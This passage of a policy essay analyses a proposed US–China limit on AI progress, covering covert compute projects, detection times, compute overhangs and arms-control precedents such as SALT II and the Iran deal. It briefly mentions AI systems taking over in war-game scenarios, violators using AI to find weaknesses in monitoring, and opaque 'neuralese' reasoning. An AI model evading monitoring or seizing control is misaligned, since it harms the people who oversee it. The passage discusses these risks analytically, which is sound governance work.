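Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5 percent of existing chips. If all of those chips went to one covert project, it would have about a sixty-seventh of the world's compute, but better methods could make up for this. If methods improved fourfold each year, then in about three years the project would match the effective compute the whole world had at the start of the deal, since 4^3 = 64. If they improved twofold each year, it would take about six years, since 2^6 = 64.

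Both figures are well below the AI Futures Project's estimate that a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. Part of the difference may come from different assumptions about how much compute is hidden. Alexander applies the 1.5 percent to each country's own chips. If China holds 8 percent of the world's chips, as in Tom Davidson's figures, 1.5 percent of that is 0.12 percent of the world total. One of Plan A's authors describes a covert project in the scenario with computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 0.25 percent of the 200 million worldwide in early 2029. The AI Futures Project's 80 percent interval for what China could divert in the year before a deal without leaving unambiguous evidence is 0.1 to 1.4 percent, so 1.5 percent of the world's chips would be a pessimistic estimate.

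A covert project that matches the world's starting position may still not have enough effective compute for an intelligence explosion. The last row below assumes it needs 100 times more.

| Compute the project hides | Gain it needs from methods | Years if methods improve 1.5 times a year | 2 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of the world's | 67 times | 10.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
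| 0.25 percent of the world's | 400 times | 14.8 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 percent of China's | 830 times | 16.6 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 percent of the world's, with a goal 100 times higher | 6,700 times | 21.7 | 12.7 | 6.4 |

None of these cases lasts a decade at fourfold progress. The paper's estimate therefore depends heavily on the covert project's methods improving slowly. The paper gives two reasons to expect this. Experiments need compute, so a project with few chips can run few of them. Plan A's preference for larger training runs over new methods would also leave a covert project less to copy.

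Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in compute makes research three times slower, which leads to a similar answer. If that pattern continues, a 67-fold cut makes research about 7.4 times slower. In the AI Futures Project's rough example, companies at full speed need 20 months to get from automated programming to superintelligence, so the covert project would need about 12 years. But no single company has all the world's compute. If the example describes a company with a fifth of it, the covert project has 13 times less compute than that company and would need under six years. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

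These calculations also depend on how fast everyone else is advancing. A covert project can eventually overtake the visible frontier under a halt, but under a rate cap the frontier keeps moving. If the cap holds the frontier's effective compute to 58 percent growth a year, a project hiding 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need 4.5 years to overtake it if the project's methods improved fourfold a year, and 18 years if they improved twofold. If companies publish their methods and the cap applies only to compute, the covert project gains nothing on them from better methods and falls further behind as legal data centres grow. It could still be dangerous if it crossed a threshold the others had agreed not to cross.

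### Detection time against breakout time

A covert project fails if the other side can find it, confirm what it is doing and respond before it gains a decisive advantage. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it each year. The project then has a 51 percent chance of staying hidden for three years, 26 percent for six and 11 percent for ten. If governments need a year to confirm the evidence and respond, inspectors must find a three-year project within two years, and their chance of failing rises to 64 percent. The same inspectors could be good enough if the AI Futures Project is right that a covert project would take a decade, but would fail more often than not if methods improve fourfold a year.

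The time available to detect cheating also shrinks as AI improves. In the AI Futures Project's example, the last step, from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence, takes two months. A project working 7.4 times more slowly would need about 15 months. A covert project that somehow began with an expert-level system would have a 76 percent chance of staying hidden long enough to complete this step, even if governments could respond immediately. One of Plan A's authors accepts that covert projects are much more worrying if a deal starts when AI research is already largely automated. He expects better tools, including lie detection, to give the parties great confidence by 2040 that no such project exists. Inspectors would need much of that improvement by the mid-2030s, when expert-level systems arrive in Plan A.

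Cheating in a declared data centre could be faster still, because the chips are already there. A large training run takes months, but copying the finished model takes far less time. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training, rapid challenge inspections and penalties that grow with the violation, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres would be a much harsher response and would need correspondingly strong evidence.

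Daley also considers an agreement that would require each country to declare large training runs in advance but would not limit their size. This is much weaker than a rate cap, but it could still help rivals renegotiate, because each would know that a change was coming. He thinks governments might accept it if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

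### How much doubt governments would accept

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley explains that records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and how fast it could mobilise in a crisis. More powerful AI could later extract secrets from data that looked harmless when inspectors collected it. A government that fears this will share less, giving its rival more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Daley wants inspectors' systems to collect only what they need and to let the inspected country confirm this, but he considers it unproven that such a system could withstand a hostile state.

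Instruments cannot determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both figures reflected political judgements about risk and did not come directly from the science. The two sides could not agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

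Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable violation as proof that nobody can verify compliance. Daley suggests that experts from both countries test verification methods together before their governments commit to negotiating positions. The precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ideas later used in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

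The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two governments have not yet gone that far. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government had explained how this would work when Udinmwen (2026) reported the agreement in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

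## Whether unused chips and methods would make a breakdown worse

If an agreement limits how companies use chips and methods, factories still make chips and researchers still develop methods, so the stock that companies have but may not use grows for as long as the limit lasts. People who write about AI call this stock an overhang. If the agreement collapsed, its former members could use the whole overhang at once and perhaps make several years of postponed progress in a few months.

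### The gap between the cap and the hardware

The problem came up as soon as Cleo Nardo proposed limiting the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year in 2023. One reader thought the limit should rise slightly faster than hardware improves, since otherwise a large overhang of unused hardware would always remain and someone could easily rush ahead. AI was moving from a small share of the world's computing to a much larger one, so training runs would naturally grow faster than computing in general. Preventing that shift would preserve the overhang, but rushing it might bring dangerous capabilities too soon, so the reader preferred to slow growth while letting AI gradually absorb the spare hardware.

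Another reader pointed out that Nardo's figure came close to this, because it is slightly faster than Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years. Over ten years, hardware would improve 32-fold and permitted runs would grow 100-fold, so the gap would shrink by about two-thirds. A third view was that governments should be willing to accept an overhang, because stopping violators from exploiting it might be easier than making powerful AI safe at short notice.

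The supply of AI chips now grows much faster than Moore's law, because manufacturers make more chips as well as better ones. If the stock's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly its recent pace, and permitted training runs grow 1.58-fold, the ratio between them rises by 58 percent a year. It would be about 10 times as large after five years and 95 times after ten. To keep the ratio constant, negotiators would have to let training runs grow 2.5-fold (0.4 OOMs) a year, or limit the chips themselves.

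### Davidson's arithmetic

Plan A would deliberately create a very large overhang by holding back new methods while letting data centres grow. The AI Futures Project chose this approach because it considers bigger training runs safer than unfamiliar techniques. In his critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder.

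His calculation starts from a supplement to Plan A, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 OOMs, so the stock grows by a factor of roughly 100 by the start of 2033. One more year at 0.7 and six at 0.2 add 1.9 OOMs, so it grows by another factor of roughly 100 by 2040.

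The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Two such increases by 2033 and four by 2040 therefore give

5 × 5 = 25 and 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625.

Davidson rounds the second figure to 600. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about 15 days after a breakdown in 2033 and about 14 hours after one in 2040.

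Every input is an estimate. The lowest growth rate in the supplement would make the figure for 2040 about 240 instead of 625, and the highest would make it about 1,600. The assumption that a tenfold cut in compute makes research five times slower matters more. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the calculation applies the same factor across four orders of magnitude. Daniel Kokotajlo's guess that research would be three times slower would give 9 and 81 instead of 25 and 625. A reader of Davidson's essay also objected that some work takes time however many chips a company has. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, the next one cannot build on it any sooner.

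| Assumption | Length in 2033 of an explosion that would have taken a year | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as fast for each tenfold increase in compute | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Three times as fast | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| Five times as fast, but extra compute cannot shorten a tenth of the work | 50 days | 37 days |

The 14-hour figure is probably far too short, because it assumes compute is the only bottleneck. But even 50 days is very little time for governments to agree on a response. Kokotajlo accepts the general point. He told 80,000 Hours that a project one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

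Unused methods would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish their discoveries and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use, so a violator could quickly adopt all the forbidden methods. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough compute for a fast intelligence explosion. Any of them might attempt one in secret, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected the others.

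How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But without a deal, a shortage of compute might have prevented any explosion, leaving a 10 percent risk of extinction. In that case, Plan A's extra data centres could cause the explosion that the plan is meant to prevent.

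### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about the overhang and proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. If the deal collapses, each country would disable the data centres the other has built since the deal began, returning both to roughly the computing power they started with. This builds the sabotage threat described by Hendrycks and colleagues into the agreement.

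Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours two ways to let the United States and China disable each other's chips, and he would use both. American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. In case someone bypassed the codes, each country would also build its data centres abroad, within its rival's reach. If Chinese troops came to seize American data centres in Mongolia, for example, the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. The economic damage would be enormous, but few people would have to die, and a strike there would be less likely to start a world war than missiles fired at Northern Virginia.

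Davidson's first doubt is whether inspectors would detect an explosion in time. If it takes two weeks and they need several days to confirm it, they may be too late. A violator could copy its new models and methods to a safe place as it went along, and so begin the next race far ahead even if it lost its data centres. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson would require AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits that the people who strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses. Kokotajlo would instead have data centres publish records of their research as it happened, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project without waiting for an auditor's next visit.

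Davidson also doubts that a country could act quickly enough once it learned of a violation. The violator might have secretly disabled the codes, or be ready to fly in troops to defend its data centres. He suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites. Adding more members would make the arrangement harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could together start an explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

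He worries most that governments would choose not to punish a violator, because a country that did so would lose its own data centres in return. The same fear of retaliation that keeps the peace between nuclear powers would let violators go unpunished.

Punishing a violator would also do more damage to both sides each year. Destroying its data centres would not be enough, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild them. The punishing country would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and expect to lose its own. By the late 2030s, that could mean most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and the pressure to spare a whole economy would be far greater.

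Rising costs make it harder to justify destroying a violator's compute. Suppose that letting the violator continue carries some chance of losing everything, while destroying its compute would certainly stop it but cost the punishing country a fixed share of what it has. That country should act only if the chance is larger than the share. If the share lost equals AI's share of the economy, the chance of disaster must exceed 10 percent when AI is a tenth of the economy, and 60 percent when AI is 60 percent of it.

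Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, since otherwise a country could use the threat to win a dispute about tariffs. Governments would settle lesser quarrels through ordinary diplomacy and destroy compute only to prevent something they feared even more. But he concedes that a case between these two would be difficult. A new American president might favour rapid progress, and companies might claim, after real advances in safety research, to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries might have doubts but not be frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States would go ahead despite their threats. Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present course, because governments would have had several years to examine the evidence.

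The bargaining model supports both sides of this argument. When fighting destroys 40 percent of the benefit, a deal can cover any one-year shift in power, so a destructive punishment makes war less likely. But this is because the declining state would rather accept bad terms than fight, and a violator could count on that.

### Limiting hardware or limiting methods

Davidson leans towards the opposite of Plan A. Under his approach, governments would ban new data centres and chip factories but let methods improve slowly. If the deal broke down, companies would have better methods but no large stock of idle chips, and building more would take time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that projects involving more compute take longer to go from start to use. Robots that build factories could shorten the wait, so a freeze on chips would work best if robot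 production were also limited.

A cap on how fast the chip stock grows lies between the two. The table applies the AI Futures Project's factor of five to three rules that start in 2030.

| Rule for the world's chip stock | Compute in 2033 | Speed of an explosion in 2033 | Compute in 2040 | Speed of an explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 times | 25 times | 10,000 times | 625 times |
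| Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year | 4 times | 2.6 times | 100 times | 25 times |
| Freeze | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

These figures leave out better methods, which would speed up an explosion under all three rules. But a limit on hardware may also slow progress in methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, assuming that spending on compute also drives progress in methods. They conclude that the logarithm of this length grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If tasks become seven times as long in a year when compute grows fivefold, they would become only about 1.75 times as long in a year when compute grows 58 percent. The model's assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is what Davidson fears most, and the experimental evidence for that assumption is limited.

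Kokotajlo called Davidson's alternative very reasonable and said he would be happy with it, but he preferred Plan A for several reasons. He argued that chips, unlike methods, can be destroyed. New methods are also more likely than larger models to disrupt the techniques that keep AI systems under control. Many models now reason in written words that people can read, but more efficient designs might reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot follow. If the readable design needed ten times as much compute, companies with extra chips could still keep it, but with a fixed stock of chips, keeping it would make their work ten times slower.

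A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought adds that progress in methods is less predictable than progress in chips. One discovery could let models learn from far fewer examples, and the two governments would have to argue about which research to allow. Methods also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson would reduce this risk with better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on hardware outside the legal projects.

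Davidson's main argument for starting with methods is that governments could change their minds later. If the new systems proved too hard to control, countries could bring more chips into use, although this would take a while. Switching from chips to methods would mean scrapping expensive data centres and factories. Kokotajlo's point is that a country can physically destroy its chips but cannot forget a method, while Davidson's is that it may refuse to destroy them for political reasons. Davidson's point seems more important for an agreement that could collapse at any election.

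One person who worked on Plan A would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve as fast as the remaining hardware allowed. This person thinks that restriction alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would not remove every overhang, because engineers would keep designing better chips. Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that stopping such progress entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

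### Speed against safety knowledge

A mostly favourable commentary on Plan A questions whether a faster explosion would be much more dangerous. On this view, the risk depends mainly on how well people understand alignment when the explosion starts. Each year under the deal adds to that understanding, which counteracts the danger from extra chips. The explosion also would not necessarily go as fast as the hardware allowed, since people and AI systems would have some influence over its speed.

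*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how an overhang could reduce the danger. In its model, each level of capability carries a certain risk per month, so total risk depends on how long developers spend at each level. If compute stays constant, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds risk. If compute keeps growing during the pause, developers resume with more of it and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated risk while developers wait but subtracts 0.201 afterwards.

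The result can reverse if the monthly risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Suppose progress is 25 times as fast, so that each stage lasts a twenty-fifth as long. If the monthly risk stays the same, the total risk falls to a twenty-fifth. If the monthly risk rises 25-fold, the total is unchanged, and if it rises with the square of speed, the total is 25 times as large. Ten years of safety research that cut the risk tenfold would not offset that 25-fold increase. Nobody knows which case is right, but at very high speeds people would have little time to notice and correct a failure, so the risk could well rise steeply.

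The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing games that begin with a deal like Plan A, and they usually end better than games without one. But in a recent game, the players restricted compute without checking how anyone used it. They learned little about safety in several years, partly because few people could work with the AI systems, so the overhang grew without the knowledge that was supposed to offset it. A new administration then lifted the limits, companies moved very quickly to superintelligence, and the AI systems took over. Kokotajlo recalled that something like this had happened about twice. Such games show what informed people find plausible, but they don't measure how likely it is.

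Better safety knowledge would do less to improve relations between rivals. A country that secretly built a perfectly obedient superintelligence would still gain a decisive advantage over the others. If it were confident that it could control the system, it would also lose one of its best reasons to keep to the deal, as in Kokotajlo's example of the new president.

### The growing reward for breaking the cap

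Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the compute that two rivals use for frontier training, and the weaker state starts with 30 percent. Both countries' chip stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, but a cap limits growth in their training compute to 58 percent. While both comply, the weaker state's chance stays at 30 percent. If it suddenly used all its idle chips, its chance would rise before its rival could respond.

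| Years under the cap | Lawful shift that year | Violator's chance of winning | Shift from a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

With the earlier values for patience and the cost of war, a deal can cover a shift of about 0.13 in one year, so by the second year a violation would already cause a larger shift than that. The two governments could meet every year, find that both had fully complied, and agree on the next small increase, while the reward for breaking the agreement kept growing.

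The other state could restore the balance by using its own idle chips if it had time, as it probably would in an intelligence explosion lasting a year. If the explosion lasted only two weeks, a head start of a few days might be decisive, so each government would have to consider moving first in case the other did.

Capping the chip stock itself would reduce what a country could gain from a violation. The country could still move chips from serving customers to research, but if research normally used a fifth of them, this would increase its research computing power at most fivefold, whether it did so in the first year or the tenth. A larger increase would require building new data centres, which takes longer and is much harder to hide.

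## Earlier limits on the pace of arms programmes

A cap on the speed of AI progress would have few precedents, because most arms agreements limit the number of weapons or ban them. Governments have occasionally tried to slow the improvement of weapons, but they struggled to get the weaker side's consent and to measure small changes, and the expiry of limits also caused trouble.

### Freezes proposed before 1914

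In August 1898 the Russian government invited the other powers to a conference on armaments. Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns, which Russia could not easily afford, and the Russian war minister wanted a private deal under which neither country would adopt them for ten years. According to EBSCO, the finance minister thought that a ten-year international moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

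By the time the conference opened at The Hague on May 18, 1899, the Russians were asking for less. They proposed fixing the peacetime size of armies, and army budgets, for five years, and naval budgets for three. Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, replied that Germans were not collapsing under the cost of their army. He also argued that the number of soldiers was a poor measure of military strength, which also depended on training, fortresses and railways. Russia could have kept to the freeze and still built railways towards the German border. The same objection applies to a limit on training compute, because developers could still improve their methods. The conference ended on July 29 with no limit. In its final act, which the ICRC reproduces, the conference expressed only the wish that governments "may examine the possibility" of limiting their forces and war budgets.

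On March 18, 1912, Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, suggested that Britain and Germany take a "holiday" and start no large warships in 1913. He expected Germany to start three that year and Britain to start five in response. The International Churchill Society (2015) counts three such public offers before 1914. In the last, made in October 1913, he proposed to delay four British ships by twelve months if Germany delayed two.

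Britain was aiming for about 16 large warships to every 10 German ones. Suppose the fleets stood at exactly 16 and 10. If Britain added five ships in a year and Germany three, the British lead would grow from six ships to eight, and the ratio would hardly change. If both countries paused building that year, the lead would stay at six, so judged by that year alone, Germany had nothing to lose from a pause.

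Germany's objection to a common pause makes more sense over a longer period. German leaders hoped that the cost of staying ahead would eventually push Britain into political concessions, above all a promise of neutrality in a European war, which the two governments discussed without success in 1912. A pause would have preserved Britain's lead at less expense. Germany would also have saved money, but it would have given up its main means of pressure.

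In public, German critics relied more on practical objections. In March 1913, according to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913), some Berlin newspapers claimed that the real aim was to let shipyards, presumably British ones, catch up on late orders, while German yards that were short of work would have to close. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more polite. Papers Past's *Britain and Germany* reports that he called the mere possibility of such an offer a great step forward, but said Germany would wait for concrete proposals. By the autumn, according to Papers Past's *A Naval Holiday*, the leading Conservative newspaper was calling the idea unworthy of serious discussion and insisting that the German fleet had nothing to do with England. In February 1914 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built that fleet, described what amounted to a small overhang, saying that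 Germany would have to make up the postponed ships the following year, which would disrupt both its yards and its budget.

Churchill did little to meet these objections. Hansard (1913) records that when an MP asked him in August 1913 to define the offer in a way that dealt with other countries' difficulties, he said he had nothing to add to his March statement. He had little support at home either. The International Churchill Society describes opposition from the Conservatives, who thought the plan unworkable, a hostile press and the officials who made British foreign policy.

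Russia in 1899 and Germany in 1913 were each behind in an arms competition. Russia expected to fall further behind and wanted a freeze, while Germany still hoped to gain and refused one, so a state's expectations seem to matter more than its rank. If Chinese leaders think their companies are catching up in AI, they have Germany's reason to refuse a common limit. If they believe the American lead has grown since the summer, they may be closer to Russia's position.

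The comparison with AI is weakest on inspection and the size of the lead. A battleship took two to three years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, so neither navy could have secretly built a fleet during a one-year pause. Britain's naval lead of 16 to 10 was also much smaller than the American lead in AI chips, which is roughly ten to one on the figures Tom Davidson uses. A freeze would have left Germany with a navy that Britain had to take seriously, but freezing the current chip ratio might leave China with very little to bargain with.

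### The 5 percent rule for missiles

The second SALT treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed on June 18, 1979, came much closer to limiting improvement in small steps (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Besides limiting the number of launchers, it let each side test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. Any others had to be of a type that had flown by May 1, 1979.

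The two governments therefore had to define "new". A missile was a new type if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant from the old missile, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent. Throw-weight is the weight of what a missile delivers, including the re-entry vehicles that protect the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. If the old missile had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, its successor's could be anywhere from 950 to 1,050 kilograms without making it a new type.

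SALT II set its 5 percent margin relative to the missile as it stood in 1979. If the baseline had instead been the previous version, six successive increases of 5 percent would have compounded to 34 percent. Because SALT II prevented this accumulation, which a rate cap deliberately allows, it resembled a level cap with some tolerance. The same margin applied to the one permitted new type after its twenty-fifth test launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner.

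The Carter administration first wanted to ban almost all modifications, including better guidance, but the American military had planned improvements of its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), officials also realised that aerial photography and remote monitoring could not easily detect changes smaller than 5 percent, so that became the limit. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the rule in 1978. One senior American official expected it to permit "endless, elegant modifications" within the fixed dimensions.

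Guidance was the most important omission. By the standard formula, a warhead's effect on a hardened missile silo is proportional to

(explosive yield)^(2/3) / (typical miss distance)².

Halving the miss distance makes a warhead four times as effective, a gain that would otherwise take eight times the yield. A missile could therefore become far more threatening without getting any larger. Ralph Earle, who led the American negotiators at the end of the SALT talks, later described the limit on new types of missile as "only a gesture" towards the controls on quality that Washington had wanted, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

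Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had the right to inspect the other's missiles. Each relied on what the treaty called national technical means, chiefly satellites, radar and listening stations, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites could photograph a missile, but estimating its weight depended largely on telemetry, the data that a test missile radios to the ground. A typical flight transmitted 40 to 60 channels of it, according to the Washington Post. Secrecy about this method was so strict that for several years American negotiators could not say the word "telemetry", even while trying to protect their access to it, and a Soviet negotiator was the one who finally raised the subject.

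The treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless encryption impeded verification, but it did not specify how to determine when that happened. *SALT Shakers*, a press article on the dispute, explains that both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt. A more exact rule would also have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. AI verification methods now under development face the same difficulty, because a government that specifies exactly what information it needs also reveals what it can already observe.

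### The dispute over the SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a large missile that Americans called the SS-24, and declared it to be its one new type. On February 8, 1983, it tested another, the SS-25, with a single warhead and a mobile launcher. When the Americans asked about it, Soviet officials said it was a modernised SS-13, a 1960s missile of which they had deployed only 60. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three stages and solid fuel, so the argument was about their size and weight.

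The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, and *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will* reports an administration view that it was double. On these figures, the increase was ten to twenty times the permitted margin. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's.

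The United States could not easily refute him, because it had never collected complete data on the SS-13 when the Soviet Union tested it in the 1960s. The missile's payload also depended on its range. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2*, it could travel 10,000 to 12,000 kilometres with a 500-kilogram nose cone, but only 4,000 to 5,000 with a 1,400-kilogram one. The treaty defined throw-weight without specifying a range. The Soviet Union also encrypted much of the SS-25's telemetry.

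The second charge was that the SS-25's single re-entry vehicle was too light. To stop either side from suddenly adding warheads, the treaty required a single re-entry vehicle on a missile of this kind to make up at least half the throw-weight. American intelligence estimated the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 percent. Soviet officials denied this and implied that they had flown a lighter package of instruments in place of the real vehicle. The Federation of American Scientists, which favoured arms control, thought that even at 40 percent there would hardly be room for one more warhead.

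| Date | American position on the SS-25 |
|---|---|
| March 1983 | President Reagan says it is difficult to find hard evidence of a violation |
| January 1984 | Evidence "somewhat ambiguous", but a "probable violation" |
| October 1985 | An "unquestionable violation", with deployment under way |
| June 1986 | 72 missiles deployed, each one a violation |

The 1984 wording comes from Reagan's report to Congress, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984). The 1985 verdict comes from his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. The Senate had never ratified the treaty, so both governments observed it as a political commitment, and it expired at the end of 1985. In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing Soviet violations as one reason.

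The Soviet Union's own data for the 1991 START treaty later undermined its case, putting the SS-13's throw-weight at 600 kilograms and the SS-25's at 1,000, a difference of 67 percent. If the two governments had recorded the weight of each existing missile in 1979, their disagreement would have been much narrower. The data they exchanged with SALT II covered only the numbers of weapons. The *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* partly corrected this by requiring two preannounced test flights for every new type of missile.

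Negotiators on AI could avoid the same mistake by agreeing on reference models and recording their performance before any limit took effect. They would still have less time than the missile negotiators had. After the first test, the United States took 32 months to go from suspicion to saying publicly that it was certain. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best AI models would gain about 37 points on the Epoch index in that time, more than the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, which initially scored 166.

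The superpowers could tolerate such a long dispute because little depended on it. Each had thousands of other warheads, and many American analysts thought a mobile missile with one warhead was safer for both sides than large missiles in fixed silos, since it was a less tempting target. A violation of the same relative size in AI research could matter much more if it let one country automate that research first. Missiles are also easier to monitor than AI models, because they fly through open sky and their length doesn't change after deployment. A company can greatly increase what a finished AI model can do by giving it better tools or further training.

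### A year's warning in Iran

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that limited how quickly it could make the material for a nuclear weapon. Officials measured this by breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the agreement and about a year under it. Building a usable weapon from the material would have taken longer.

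Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and the arithmetic is roughly

breakout time = enrichment work needed / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each).

The usual figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so together they would have needed slightly more than a year. Starting with partly enriched uranium would have been faster, so the agreement also cut Iran's stock of it from around 10,000 kilograms to 300.

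Like effective compute, enrichment capacity is the quantity of hardware multiplied by its efficiency. If Iran had replaced each permitted centrifuge with one six times as productive, its breakout time would have fallen from twelve months to two. The negotiators therefore limited research as well. For about ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, in small numbers, and could not accumulate the enriched product. After eight and a half years, it could test the two best models in groups of up to 30.

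| Commitment | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, with a stock of 300 kilograms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Critics such as the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, objected that Iran could get close to a bomb simply by waiting, without breaking any rule. By the early 2030s, they argued, it could have a large, legal enrichment industry, better centrifuges and money from trade. Barack Obama conceded part of this in April 2015, when he said that breakout time could shrink almost to zero by the deal's thirteenth to fifteenth year.

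The agreement's supporters answered that a year was enough time to detect a breakout, restore sanctions or, as a last resort, bomb the sites. Iran's promise never to build nuclear weapons had no expiry date, and inspectors would learn much about its programme in the meantime. A future American president would have the same military options as Obama, and better information about where to use them. Without an agreement, Iran could have reached the same position years earlier.

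The one-year breakout time left room for slow inspections. Iran could delay access to suspicious sites for up to 24 days, about 7 percent of that year. By early 2023, when Iran had abandoned most of the limits, a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days, so a violator could have finished before the inspectors' deadline. An agreement on AI would need a margin similar to the original one. Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion after a breakdown in 2033 would take 15 days, which would leave almost no margin.

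### How the Iran agreement ended

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal before its nuclear limits expired, so it is not known whether Iran would have kept to them until then. Donald Trump withdrew on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. He objected to the expiry dates, the absence of limits on missiles, and Iran's conduct in the region. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. From April 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. It also reduced the inspectors' access.

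Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and other targets on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer verify where that uranium was. A wider American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026.

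Krainin's condition for war suggests that a known expiry date can weaken an agreement long before that date. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal partly fits this. Trump withdrew more than seven years before the centrifuge limits were due to end, and he gave their expiry as one of his reasons. But the deal had become a partisan issue in the United States, and another president might well have kept it. The 2025 attacks on Iran came after the limits had collapsed, so they cannot show that expiry dates lead to war.

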